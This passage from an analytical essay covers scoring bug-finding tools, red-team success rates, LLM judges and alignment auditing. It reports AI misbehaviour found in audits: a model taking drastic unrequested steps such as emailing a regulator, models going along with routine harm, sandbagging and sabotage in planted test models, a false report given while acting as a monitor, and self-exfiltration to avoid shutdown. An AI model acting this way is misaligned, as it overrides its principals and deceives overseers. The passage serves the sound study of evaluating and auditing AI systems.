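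| Score | Cautious | Balanced | Broad | Order, best first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findings reported | 20 | 80 | 320 | Broad, balanced, cautious |
| Correct findings | 19 | 56 | 80 | Broad, balanced, cautious |
| Precision | 95% | 70% | 25% | Cautious, balanced, broad |
| Recall | 19% | 56% | 80% | Broad, balanced, cautious |
| F1 | 32% | 62% | 38% | Balanced, broad, cautious |
| F3 | 21% | 57% | 66% | Broad, balanced, cautious |
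| Precision in 40 reviews | 48% | 85% | 75% | Balanced, broad, cautious |
| Cost per confirmed finding | $74 | $68 | $168 | Balanced, cautious, broad |

The row for 40 reviews assumes that each tool lists its most confident findings first, and that 34 of the first 40 are correct for the balanced tool and 30 for the broad tool. If the broad tool listed its findings in random order, only about 10 of its first 40 would be correct. The cautious tool reports only 20 findings, 19 of them correct, so it leaves half of the reviews unused and scores 19 out of 40.

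### How to game each score

A developer can raise the number of findings by reporting every suspicious line or by splitting one fault into several reports. Counting only correct findings removes the reward for invented ones but doesn't penalise them.

Precision has the opposite weakness, because a tool that reports one certain bug and stops has a precision of 100%. Something similar happened in DARPA's AIxCC competition, without anybody cheating. The competing systems had to judge 13 alerts about possible faults, eight of which were valid. Trail of Bits' system answered only when it had a crash that matched the alert. According to Zhang and colleagues, it judged one alert, got it right and earned 1.0 point. Team 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged all 13, got 10 right (77%) and earned 9.7 points.

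A tool can get perfect recall by flagging everything. Recall also depends on N, the total number of faults, which can be miscounted. The AIxCC systems together found 54 of the planted faults. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the total as 70, later corrected to 63. The correction alone raised the systems' combined recall from 77% to 86%.

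F-beta discourages reporting just one certain bug, which would give an F1 of only 2% in the example (2 / 101), but it can still reward guessing. An extra finding with chance q of being right adds one to n and, on average, q to t. The score therefore rises on average if q is greater than t / (β²N + n), which equals F-beta divided by (1 + β²). For the balanced tool, this threshold is 31% under F1 and 5.7% under F3.

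If the evaluator reviews only the top k findings, a tool can raise its score by filling the top of its list with trivial faults that are certain to be real. The evaluator also has to divide the number of real findings by k, even when the tool reports fewer than k. Otherwise, a tool could get a perfect score by reporting a single bug it is sure of.

The easiest way to flatter the cost per confirmed finding is to leave out the checking. Semgrep gives a cost per true positive for the four AI set-ups in its benchmark, apparently without the time people spend on checks. Adding the checking cost divided by precision, at $40 a check, gives the last column:

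| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Published cost | Cost with checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep's product, Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 | $58 |
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 | $57 |
| Prompt only, GPT-5.5 | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 | $59 |
| Claude Security, Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 | $135 |

By the published figures, Claude Security cost more than a hundred times as much as Semgrep's product, but only a little over twice as much once the cost of checking findings is included. With checking included, Semgrep's product is no longer cheaper than a plain prompt, and its advantage is higher recall.

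### RealVuln and the choice of β

Pellew and Raza rank the scanners in RealVuln by F3. They argue that an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, so a miss can lead to a breach, while a false positive takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Their own scanner, Kolega.Dev, comes first with 73.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7. Under F1, Sonnet leads with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev is sixth with 52.4.

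Kolega.Dev takes the lead at a β of about 1.3, where a missed fault counts as 1.7 false findings. Anyone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm would therefore rank it first, even if they suspect the company chose F3 to favor its own product. Pellew and Raza disclosed the conflict of interest, published F1 and F2 alongside F3, and released the labels and scanner outputs (though not the scanner itself), so readers can apply another weight.

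The paper's own table contradicts its claim that security-specialised scanners beat general models "under all metrics". Five general models had a higher F1 than Kolega.Dev, one of the two specialised scanners. The other, GitHub's SecLab agent, had an F3 of 8.4, lower than all the general models and two of the three rule-based tools.

The larger problem with F3 is that it would encourage developers to report findings that are probably wrong if they started competing on it. At a score of 73.0, any extra finding with more than a 7.3% chance of being right raises the score. A tool that reported all 676 vulnerabilities in RealVuln along with 6,084 false findings would have a precision of 10% and an F3 of 52.6, slightly higher than the F3 of Sonnet, whose precision was 79%.

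### How AIxCC penalised inaccuracy

The AIxCC final rewarded discoveries and reduced the reward for inaccurate work. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), an input that crashed the program earned up to 2 points, a working patch up to 6 and a correct verdict on an alert up to 1. These values fell to half over the time allowed. A "bundle" linking submissions about the same fault could earn up to 7 points, or lose points if the link was wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflected how much developer time each kind of submission would save or waste.

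For each challenge, DARPA multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier, where r is the share of accurate submissions:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.992 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.938 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.870 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.344 | 66% |

A system with 70% accuracy lost almost nothing, but the penalty grew quickly as accuracy fell below 50%. DARPA wanted to encourage accuracy and stop systems from scoring by brute force.

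Some mistakes didn't count against r:

| Counted as | Submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | A new input that reliably causes a crash; a patch selected for scoring; a correct final verdict on an alert; a correct bundle |
| Inaccurate | An input that doesn't reproduce the crash; a patch that doesn't apply or build, fixes no known fault, or duplicates another patch; a wrong or replaced verdict; a wrong or duplicate bundle |
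| Neither | A duplicate input that does cause a crash; a patch that builds but fails the program's own tests; a submission in the wrong format; a server error |

DARPA didn't penalize failed tests, because developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results. It didn't penalize duplicate crashes either, but it did penalize duplicate patches. The share r therefore isn't the precision of vulnerability findings and isn't comparable with figures such as curl's.

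The formula did little to discourage occasional guessing. Suppose a system has submitted a crash, a patch and a bundle linking them, worth 12 points at full value. It now guesses at a patch for another fault. A wrong guess lowers r to 75% and the score by about 0.05 points, while a right one adds 6 points, so guessing is worthwhile with only about a 1% chance of being right. Ten wrong guesses would lower the score by 4.2 points in total.

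The finalists responded differently. Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by a crash, according to *AIxCC finals* (2025) by Trail of Bits, which was itself a finalist and based its account on interviews before the results were out. In the example above, two such patches raise the expected score if each has at least about a 2.5% chance of being correct, so the rule looks reasonable in theory. Team Atlanta could also produce patches without a crash but, after long debate and tests on an internal benchmark, chose not to submit any.

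Zhang and colleagues give the final scores and penalties, from which the scores before the penalty follow:

| Team | Patches counted | Patches correct | Score before penalty | Penalty | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 63 | 32% | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23% | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
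| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 |

Without the penalty, Theori would have finished second, 7.0 points ahead of Trail of Bits. Instead, it finished third, 8.7 points behind, and won $1.5 million while Trail of Bits won $3 million.

Theori lost 7.2% of its points to the accuracy multiplier. Team Atlanta calculated a multiplier of about 0.90 from Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4%, which would mean a loss of nearly 10%. The figures differ because DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so many bad patches on one challenge could eliminate a system's points there without reducing its points on the others.

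Speculation may not have been a mistake. Zhang and colleagues traced Theori's low accuracy to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, probably because the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches that were not based on a crash. Together they were worth 9 to 18 points before the multiplier, which may have offset most or all of the penalty.

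Accuracy also explains little of the rest of the ranking. Shellphish lost the smallest share of its points but came fifth. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to stability, because several systems crashed or stalled during the 143-hour final. If DARPA had ranked the teams by points per dollar, Theori would have won, with 6.6 points per $1,000 against 5.5 for Trail of Bits and 3.8 for Team Atlanta.

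### When a report is worth sending

AIxCC's exponent of 4 and RealVuln's β of 3 are both judgement calls. A more direct approach is to put a price on the work. Let c be the cost of checking a report, V the value of a true finding to the people who receive it, and q the chance that the report is right. They pay c either way and gain V only if it is right, so the expected gain is:

qV − c

A report is worth sending if q > c / V, where q is the probability that the finding is right, c is the cost of checking it, and V is the harm it prevents if true, minus the cost of the fix. For example, a report that costs $40 to check and would be worth $1,000 if true is worth sending if it has more than a 4% chance of being right. V is close to zero if the recipients already know about the fault.

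Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a scan the company ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding and $72 an hour, checking one finding costs $36, and checking all of them costs about $128,000.

Whether that is a bad deal depends on V:

| Value of a true finding | Share that must be right | True findings needed |
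| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 36% | 1,285 |
| $1,000 | 3.6% | 129 |
| $10,000 | 0.4% | 13 |

Contrast Security says the vast majority of the 3,560 findings were noise, and it describes two "critical" database findings that were both false. It doesn't say how many findings were real, so readers can't tell from its figures whether the scan was worthwhile.

These figures come from a vendor that recommends a different approach, monitoring software while it runs. The half-hour per finding is an assumption, and the engineers didn't check all 3,560. Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. In a second test, three scanners returned lists of 36, 8 and 19 findings, 63 in all. The vendor counts 59 distinct findings, three of them on all three lists, but that overlap leaves at most 57 (perhaps the vendor pooled several runs). Stenberg repeated the $128,000 figure in his October 2026 slides, but that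 adds no evidence for it.

A cheap screening step can reduce the cost of checking findings by hand. Contrast Security gave 523 findings to a panel of three AI models, which confirmed 14.9% of them, or about 78. Engineers found that half of the confirmed findings were false. Checking those 78 by hand costs $2,800 and yields about 39 real faults, at $72 each, while checking all 523 would cost nearly $19,000. But the panel referred another 57% for further analysis, and any real faults among those have yet to be confirmed.

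For an open-source project, c can be much higher. If checking a report takes an eight-hour day at the same wage, c is $576. If 15% of reports are confirmed, as at curl in April, a true finding has to be worth more than $3,840 for the average report to be worth reading.

The sender's calculation is different. Contrast Security's scan cost about nine cents per finding. At that cost, a sender who can expect $500 for each confirmed report would profit from submitting any finding with more than a 0.02% chance of being confirmed, because the recipient pays for the checking. Self-interested senders will therefore submit far too many reports unless the score or the rules make them bear some of the cost of checking.

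### The case for precision

The best argument for precision is that reviewers are scarce. Stenberg points out that the number of open-source maintainers isn't growing as fast as the number of reports, and that reports rarely come with a fix. When a team can't read everything, a false report takes up the reviewer's time and also delays a real report. If the next report in the queue has an 85% chance of being worth $1,000, a report with a 25% chance of being worth the same amount should wait, even though it easily passes the 4% test.

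High precision alone doesn't limit the reviewing load, as the curl team found in 2026. A tool that sends 500 correct reports about trivial bugs can overwhelm a small team as much as one that sends nonsense. Limited review time is therefore a better reason to score a fixed number of reviews, with some weight for severity, than to score overall precision.

A second argument concerns trust. Semgrep writes that noise erodes it "faster than almost anything else", and people who stop trusting a tool stop reading its findings. This can be added to the break-even rule as an extra cost h for each false report. The expected gain becomes qV − c − (1 − q)h, which is positive if:

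q > (c + h) / (V + h)

With c at $40, V at $1,000 and h at $200, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. But h is hard to measure. Pellew and Raza mention a rule of thumb that developers lose trust when more than about 30% of findings are false, but they cite no study for it. They call this a usability concern, not a security one. The two are hard to separate, since a fault stays in the program if nobody reads the report that describes it.

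### The case for counts and recall

Missing a critical fault can cost far more than any amount of checking. If a true finding is worth $100,000, a $40 check is justified at a chance of 0.04%. RealVuln gives some support for casting a wide net. Kolega.Dev found about 210 more vulnerabilities than Sonnet and reported about 980 more findings. At $36 a check, that is about $170 for each extra vulnerability, which most companies would happily pay. (The price would be higher in ordinary code, where faults are rarer.)

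Most faults aren't critical, though, and the high value of a few doesn't justify reporting everything. The break-even rule can use a different V for each severity level. If a check costs $40, a possible critical fault valued at $10,000 is worth reporting when it has at least a 0.4% chance of being real, but a possible minor fault valued at $200 needs at least a 20% chance. A single β for all findings can't make this distinction. The rule depends on accurate severity ratings, and AI tools tend to rate severity too high.

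Pellew and Raza's point that attackers need only one success is stronger than it may look. Suppose the owners of the example program fix every fault their tool finds, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one that remains. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 98% after the cautious tool (81 faults left), 90% after the balanced tool (44 left) and 64% after the broad tool (20 left). Moving from the cautious tool to the balanced one removes 37 faults but lowers the risk by only 8 points, while moving from balanced to broad removes another 24 and lowers it by 26 points, so improving recall reduces the risk most when few faults remain.

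That calculation assumes that somebody checks all 320 of the broad tool's findings. A team with time to check only 40 would fix 30 faults with the broad tool and 34 with the balanced one. The argument from attackers favours recall for a well-staffed team, but gives an overstretched team little reason to choose the broad tool.

Automatic checking further weakens the case for precision. If a program can run a proof of concept for $1, checking the broad tool's 240 false findings costs only $240. AIxCC's organisers could leave duplicate crashes unpunished partly because software did the first round of checking. But automatic checks work much better for crashes than for permission faults, and half of the findings that passed Contrast Security's panel were false. A sensible score would therefore measure precision after the automatic check, on the findings that people will have to read, and count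 the false findings that the check filters out only as a computing cost.

Counting successes makes most sense in a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network once is capable of it, even if it fails 99 other times. A low-precision model could still be dangerous if its user can test its ideas in private. But an attacker who has to try 99 wrong ideas on a live network will probably be noticed, so the evaluator should publish the success rate per attempt along with the number of successes.

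### A combined score with a stated price

These arguments disagree mostly about c / V, the cost of a check relative to the value of a true finding. A benchmark can put that ratio directly into the score:

net score = t − (c / V) × n

The result is in units of true findings, after subtracting the cost of checking. For the three invented tools:

| c / V | Cautious | Balanced | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
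| 4% | 18.2 | 52.8 | 67.2 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 24.0 | −48.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | −8.0 | −176.0 |

The broad tool reports 240 more findings than the balanced tool and 24 more correct ones, so it scores highest when c / V is below 10%. The balanced tool reports 60 more findings than the cautious tool and 37 more correct ones, so it scores highest when c / V is between 10% and about 62%. The cautious tool scores highest above that.

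Under this score, reporting a single certain bug earns less than one point, and flooding reviewers with findings earns a negative score unless checks take very little effort. The score also doesn't need N, so it works on live software, where nobody knows how many faults exist. It can still reward trivial findings, so the evaluator should use a separate V for each severity level, based on the severity reviewers confirmed rather than the one the tool assigned. If reviewers have time for only k findings, the evaluator can apply the same formula to the first k.

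The evaluator should choose the ratio before running any tool, because choosing it after seeing the results would let them decide which tool wins. A volunteer project and a bank will have very different ratios, but if t and n are published for each severity level, both can use the same test to rank the tools for themselves.

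## Checking findings about the behaviour of AI models

A finding about an AI model is a claim that the model does something its developer or users wouldn't want, such as deceiving a customer or helping with a crime. Nothing crashes when this happens, so somebody has to read the output and judge it. The model may also answer the same request well in one run and badly in the next.

Findings about models differ in scope. "The model lied in this conversation" describes one event, which a reader can check against the transcript. "The model lies when customers ask about refunds" describes a pattern, which takes new trials to confirm. "The model is disposed to lie" also covers untested situations. A list of findings can have high precision for events and low precision for patterns, just as OSS Scanner's findings in curl were mostly real bugs but rarely vulnerabilities.

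### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge, typically another language model, counted as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies count goals rather than attacks, so each harmful request counts once, however many times the tester tried it.

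This rate isn't precision. It measures how often the target model gives in, while precision is the share of reported successes that are real. The two are connected through the judge's errors. Let α be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single responses:

observed rate = sα + f(1 − α)

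This is the bottom half of the precision formula for bug finders, with α as the base rate. Solving it for α gives a correction:

α = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 responses, and that it flags 90% of real successes (s) and 10% of other responses (f). The corrected success rate is (30% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 25%, so about 250 responses were real successes. The judge correctly flagged 225 of these and wrongly flagged 75 other responses, which gives a precision of 225/300, or 75%.

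*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To find s and f, evaluators need a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the calibration set and the test.

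Uncertainty in these estimates matters a lot when the calibration set is small. If the 10% for f came from 5 errors on 50 harmless responses, the true f could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and the corrected success rate anywhere from 30% down to 13%. With 50 errors on 500 responses, the corrected rate would be between 22% and 27%. (Both ranges treat s as known exactly.) No formula can correct for a judge that barely distinguishes successes from failures, because s − f is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise found that its checks could reveal an unreliable comparison but couldn't fully repair one that relied on a poor judge.

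The evaluator also needs separate error rates for each target model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models give in equally often and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the observed rates differ by 14 points. The values of s and f below follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
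| Real successes recognised (s) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected success rate | 50% | 50% |

### How good the judges are

Developers usually validate an automatic judge on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, where it tends to agree well with people, but red-teaming produces stranger text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 responses from four open models under attack, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The raters judged 1,437 of them harmful, which puts that judge's precision at 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside the 1,437, but it seems to have swapped the two percentages.) The raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so requiring working instructions could only lower the precision.

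The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their average accuracy was a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges are probably more accurate in normal use, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, and the sample lacked the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is still a serious problem for published success rates, since those depend on the responses that a judge flags.

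Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, much like the ten agents that confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL.

The researchers calculated success rates as in published work, then corrected them by multiplying each by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate dropped to last place after the correction. The correction removes false successes but can't add real successes the judge missed, because people labelled only the responses the judge had flagged.

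### More attempts, easier prompts

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that is 98% after 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that drew 392 responses per request for its own attack and only one for a rival. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the rival, but the two percentages measure different things.

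As a simple baseline, they also sent each harmful request, undisguised, 50 times to one of the models from another study. At least one of the 50 responses counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated attack in that study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a model never misbehaves and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses. After 100 attempts per request, the judge will have flagged at least one response for 87% of requests (1 − 0.98^100), and every flag will be wrong. When a test allows many attempts, people should therefore read the flagged responses to each request until they confirm one or have read them all.

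The choice of prompts can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the attack itself. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten prompts on political activities and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study reported success rates above 80% in that category, but answering a harmless prompt isn't a failure by the model.

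Two attack success rates are comparable only if they use the same kind of request, number of attempts and definition of success, and if the judge's errors are similar for both rates or have been corrected for. These conditions matter little when a red-teamer only wants to show that a model can misbehave, because one transcript is enough for that if somebody has checked it.

### Auditing agents and planted behaviours

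An auditing agent looks for unwanted behaviour in a model without a fixed list of requests. Researchers test such an agent on a model they have trained to have a hidden behaviour. This behaviour serves as the ground truth, as planted faults do for software.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents the company built in 2025. The first tried to uncover a model's hidden goal, which three of four human teams had found in an earlier test. It succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their results. The second wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read many merely suspicious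 transcripts to identify those behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, into models in four ways that included training them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all tools, its success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the models had been trained.

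These figures measure recall. The agent made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if at least one matched. If each successful run contained only one match, about 6% of the guesses were right even with the best tool. The other guesses weren't necessarily false, because some may have described the original model's own quirks, which the researchers hadn't removed. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent had that information, so the benchmark can't measure how often it would report a problem in a model that has none.

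Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) separates uninformative answers from "hallucinated behavior", a confident description of something the model doesn't do. A hit rate counts both equally as failures, but only hallucinated behavior leads an auditor to investigate a fault that doesn't exist.

### False accusations

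Two teams did include models without the flaw that auditors were looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then 80 more in which they could also train the models.

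In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave one human auditor at Anthropic two hours with five models. Three of the models had learned to sabotage the company's work but had not been trained to hide it. The auditor used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model invents scenarios and plays the user, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript.

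| Test | Planted behaviour detected | Innocent models accused | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbagging, before training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 25% |
| Sandbagging, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 33% |
| Overt sabotage, human with Petri | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 100% |

In the sandbagging test, accusing all five models would have given a precision of 40%, higher than the auditors achieved in either attempt. Their precision is lower still if a finding must also name the task on which the model underperformed. Before they could train the models, the auditors made seven such accusations with at least 75% confidence, and one was right.

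The samples are too small to prove, on their own, that one procedure is better than the other. Accusing three of three innocent models is compatible with a long-run false accusation rate as low as 37%, and accusing none of two is compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Taylor and colleagues had a team trying to cause false accusations. One innocent model overused double negatives, another kept switching languages, and the third was a small model padded to look like a large one. Treutlein and colleagues' innocent models had extra training too, so neither test used unmodified controls.

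The human auditor was essential in the Anthropic test. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but all five models misbehaved in minor ways, so the averages hid the serious cases. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which is a good reason to review those transcripts when the aim is to catch a saboteur. To estimate the judge's precision, people also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it flagged and some that it passed.

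### When the scenario produces the behaviour

An auditing agent creates the situations in which it observes a model, so it can provoke behaviour that wouldn't occur in real use, for example by asking leading questions. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool that altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, the agent pursued those false leads, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A model's confession is therefore poor evidence until somebody has observed the behaviour.

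Artificial details in an audit can affect its findings, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed target models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would pick the audit half the time. The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each step and revise them using the target model's criticism.

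| Target model | Ordinary audit judged more realistic | Revised audit judged more realistic | Concerning behaviour after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Models can thus still distinguish most audits from real use when asked. They may not do so unprompted, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on how often a model recognises a test. Counting the transcripts in which its output mentions that it may be in a test gives a lower limit.

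The last column is more interesting for precision. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when an unrealistic scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could reach. The revised audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 showed more concerning behaviour in the revised audits, where it often went along with harm that was part of routine work. The ordinary audits had missed this fault because their unrealistic scenarios used openly harmful requests, which it refused.

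Several projects now start from real material. Anthropic's add-on Dish runs a Petri audit with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in actual use. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, on coding tasks, Dish raised Sonnet 4.6's realism figure from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its audits from recorded coding sessions. People can also rate realism, although a model may still detect that a scenario they find realistic is a test. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every machine-written scenario, and five raters then scored the realism of each.

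The material available to the auditor also affects the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared auditors that had real transcripts, a real code base or neither, with 20 runs in most conditions and three judges. Some conditions had no results because the auditor model refused the task. An evaluator should report such gaps, since the audits that an auditor refuses are unlikely to be a random sample.

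Repeating a scenario shows whether a behaviour was a fluke, but only in that scenario. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which an auditor ran each model 20 times over several scenarios per behaviour. One of the reported rates came entirely from a single scenario. If a model misbehaves in all 20 runs of one scenario and none of the 60 runs of three others, its rate is 25%, but the sample size for predicting its behaviour in new scenarios is four, not 80. A rate of zero can also mislead. Several models in the Beam comparison never tried to copy themselves out of their environment because they hadn't noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their task, so the result doesn't show that they would have held back if they had noticed.

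### Testing patterns on new data

An auditor can look for patterns in thousands of a model's outputs, and some of the patterns found will be coincidences. If an agent considers many possible patterns and few are real, most of the patterns it reports may be false even when its false alarm rate is low, as happens with reports of rare bugs.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that looked for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers checked each reported pattern by sending the model 100 new queries. For agents that relied on their own judgement, the false discovery rate (the average share of reported patterns that are false) ranged from 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the method.

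The researchers reduced it by spending half of the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them. Each pattern receives an evidence score whose average is at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. The procedure ranks all K patterns and accepts the top k, choosing the largest k for which:

k × (score of the kth pattern) / K ≥ 1 / (tolerated false discovery rate)

With 20 patterns and a tolerated rate of 10%, a single accepted pattern needs a score of 200, but if ten qualify together, each needs only 20. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, with some tasks above it. It also cost 36% of the true discoveries on average. (A more flexible version, which doesn't fix the number of patterns in advance, recovered part of that loss.)

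Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much effort checking takes. Suppose an agent would otherwise report 100 patterns, 40 of them real. Losing 36% of the real ones would leave about 26, in a list of 28 or 29. The shorter list has the higher net score, *t* − (*c* / *V*) × *n*, if the effort of checking a pattern (*c*) is more than about a fifth of the value of a real one (*V*).

Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may hold only for the way the agent wrote its prompts. A replication using new prompts from the same generator would still confirm such a pattern, so a second team should write some of the test prompts independently.

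### Dispositions without an answer key

People can measure an auditor's precision on findings about events by reading transcripts, and on findings about patterns by running new trials. Nobody has measured it on findings about dispositions in a model that wasn't built for the purpose, because nobody knows what such a model would do in every possible situation.

Models with planted behaviours are only a partial substitute. Researchers chose those behaviours and trained them in directly, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by accident, or harder if the researchers also trained the model to hide them. The supposedly innocent controls may also misbehave. One of Treutlein and colleagues' controls gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The test's rules would have counted a sabotage accusation based on that transcript as false, even though the misbehaviour was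 real.

Nobody knows what fraction of AI models are saboteurs. An auditor's precision depends on that base rate, so it would be unknown even if the auditor's error rates were known.

Records of real use can narrow the uncertainty for common situations. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen refund requests that a model handled and find no lies, the model probably lies in fewer than 0.03% of refund requests, assuming the reviewers would have noticed any lies. But the situation in which GPT-5.5 emailed a regulator may never occur in real use. An auditor could correctly report that the model did so in, for example, 14 of 20 test runs and still be unable to calculate how often it would do so outside the test.

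## Measuring precision in AI code review

An AI code reviewer's comments are easier to check than claims about a model's character, because each comment concerns specific lines of code and the person who wrote those lines is usually available to answer questions. Precision is still hard to define, since a comment can be true and still waste the author's time.

A developer usually proposes changes to a program in a pull request, where others can comment on individual lines before anyone adds the changes to the main code. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Atlassian automated part of this process. Its tool collects the changed code, the developer's description and the related task from the company's issue tracker. One language model drafts comments, a second removes those that don't fit the code, and a small classifier keeps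 the ones most likely to lead to a change. The tool posts the remaining comments beside the relevant lines, and people decide what to do about them.

Many true comments aren't worth posting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI report on its Codex reviewer, give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook. At Uber, Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, mention warnings about slow code in places where speed doesn't matter. (People do this too. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes human reviewers leaving "a handful of nitpicks about variable naming".)

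It helps to judge a review comment's correctness, relevance and usefulness separately. A comment is correct if what it says about the code is true, relevant if it concerns the change under review and fits what the project is trying to do, and useful if it is worth the time it takes to read and act on. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who turned down a suggestion for handling missing values because the team wanted the program to stop with an error. The suggestion could have been technically sound, but it didn't fit the project.

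### One set of comments, three precision figures

Suppose an AI reviewer posts 100 comments, and someone later finds out what happened to each one. Here, only comments about serious bugs count as worth making.

| | Correct | Code changed afterwards | Worth making |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 serious bugs that the author fixed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
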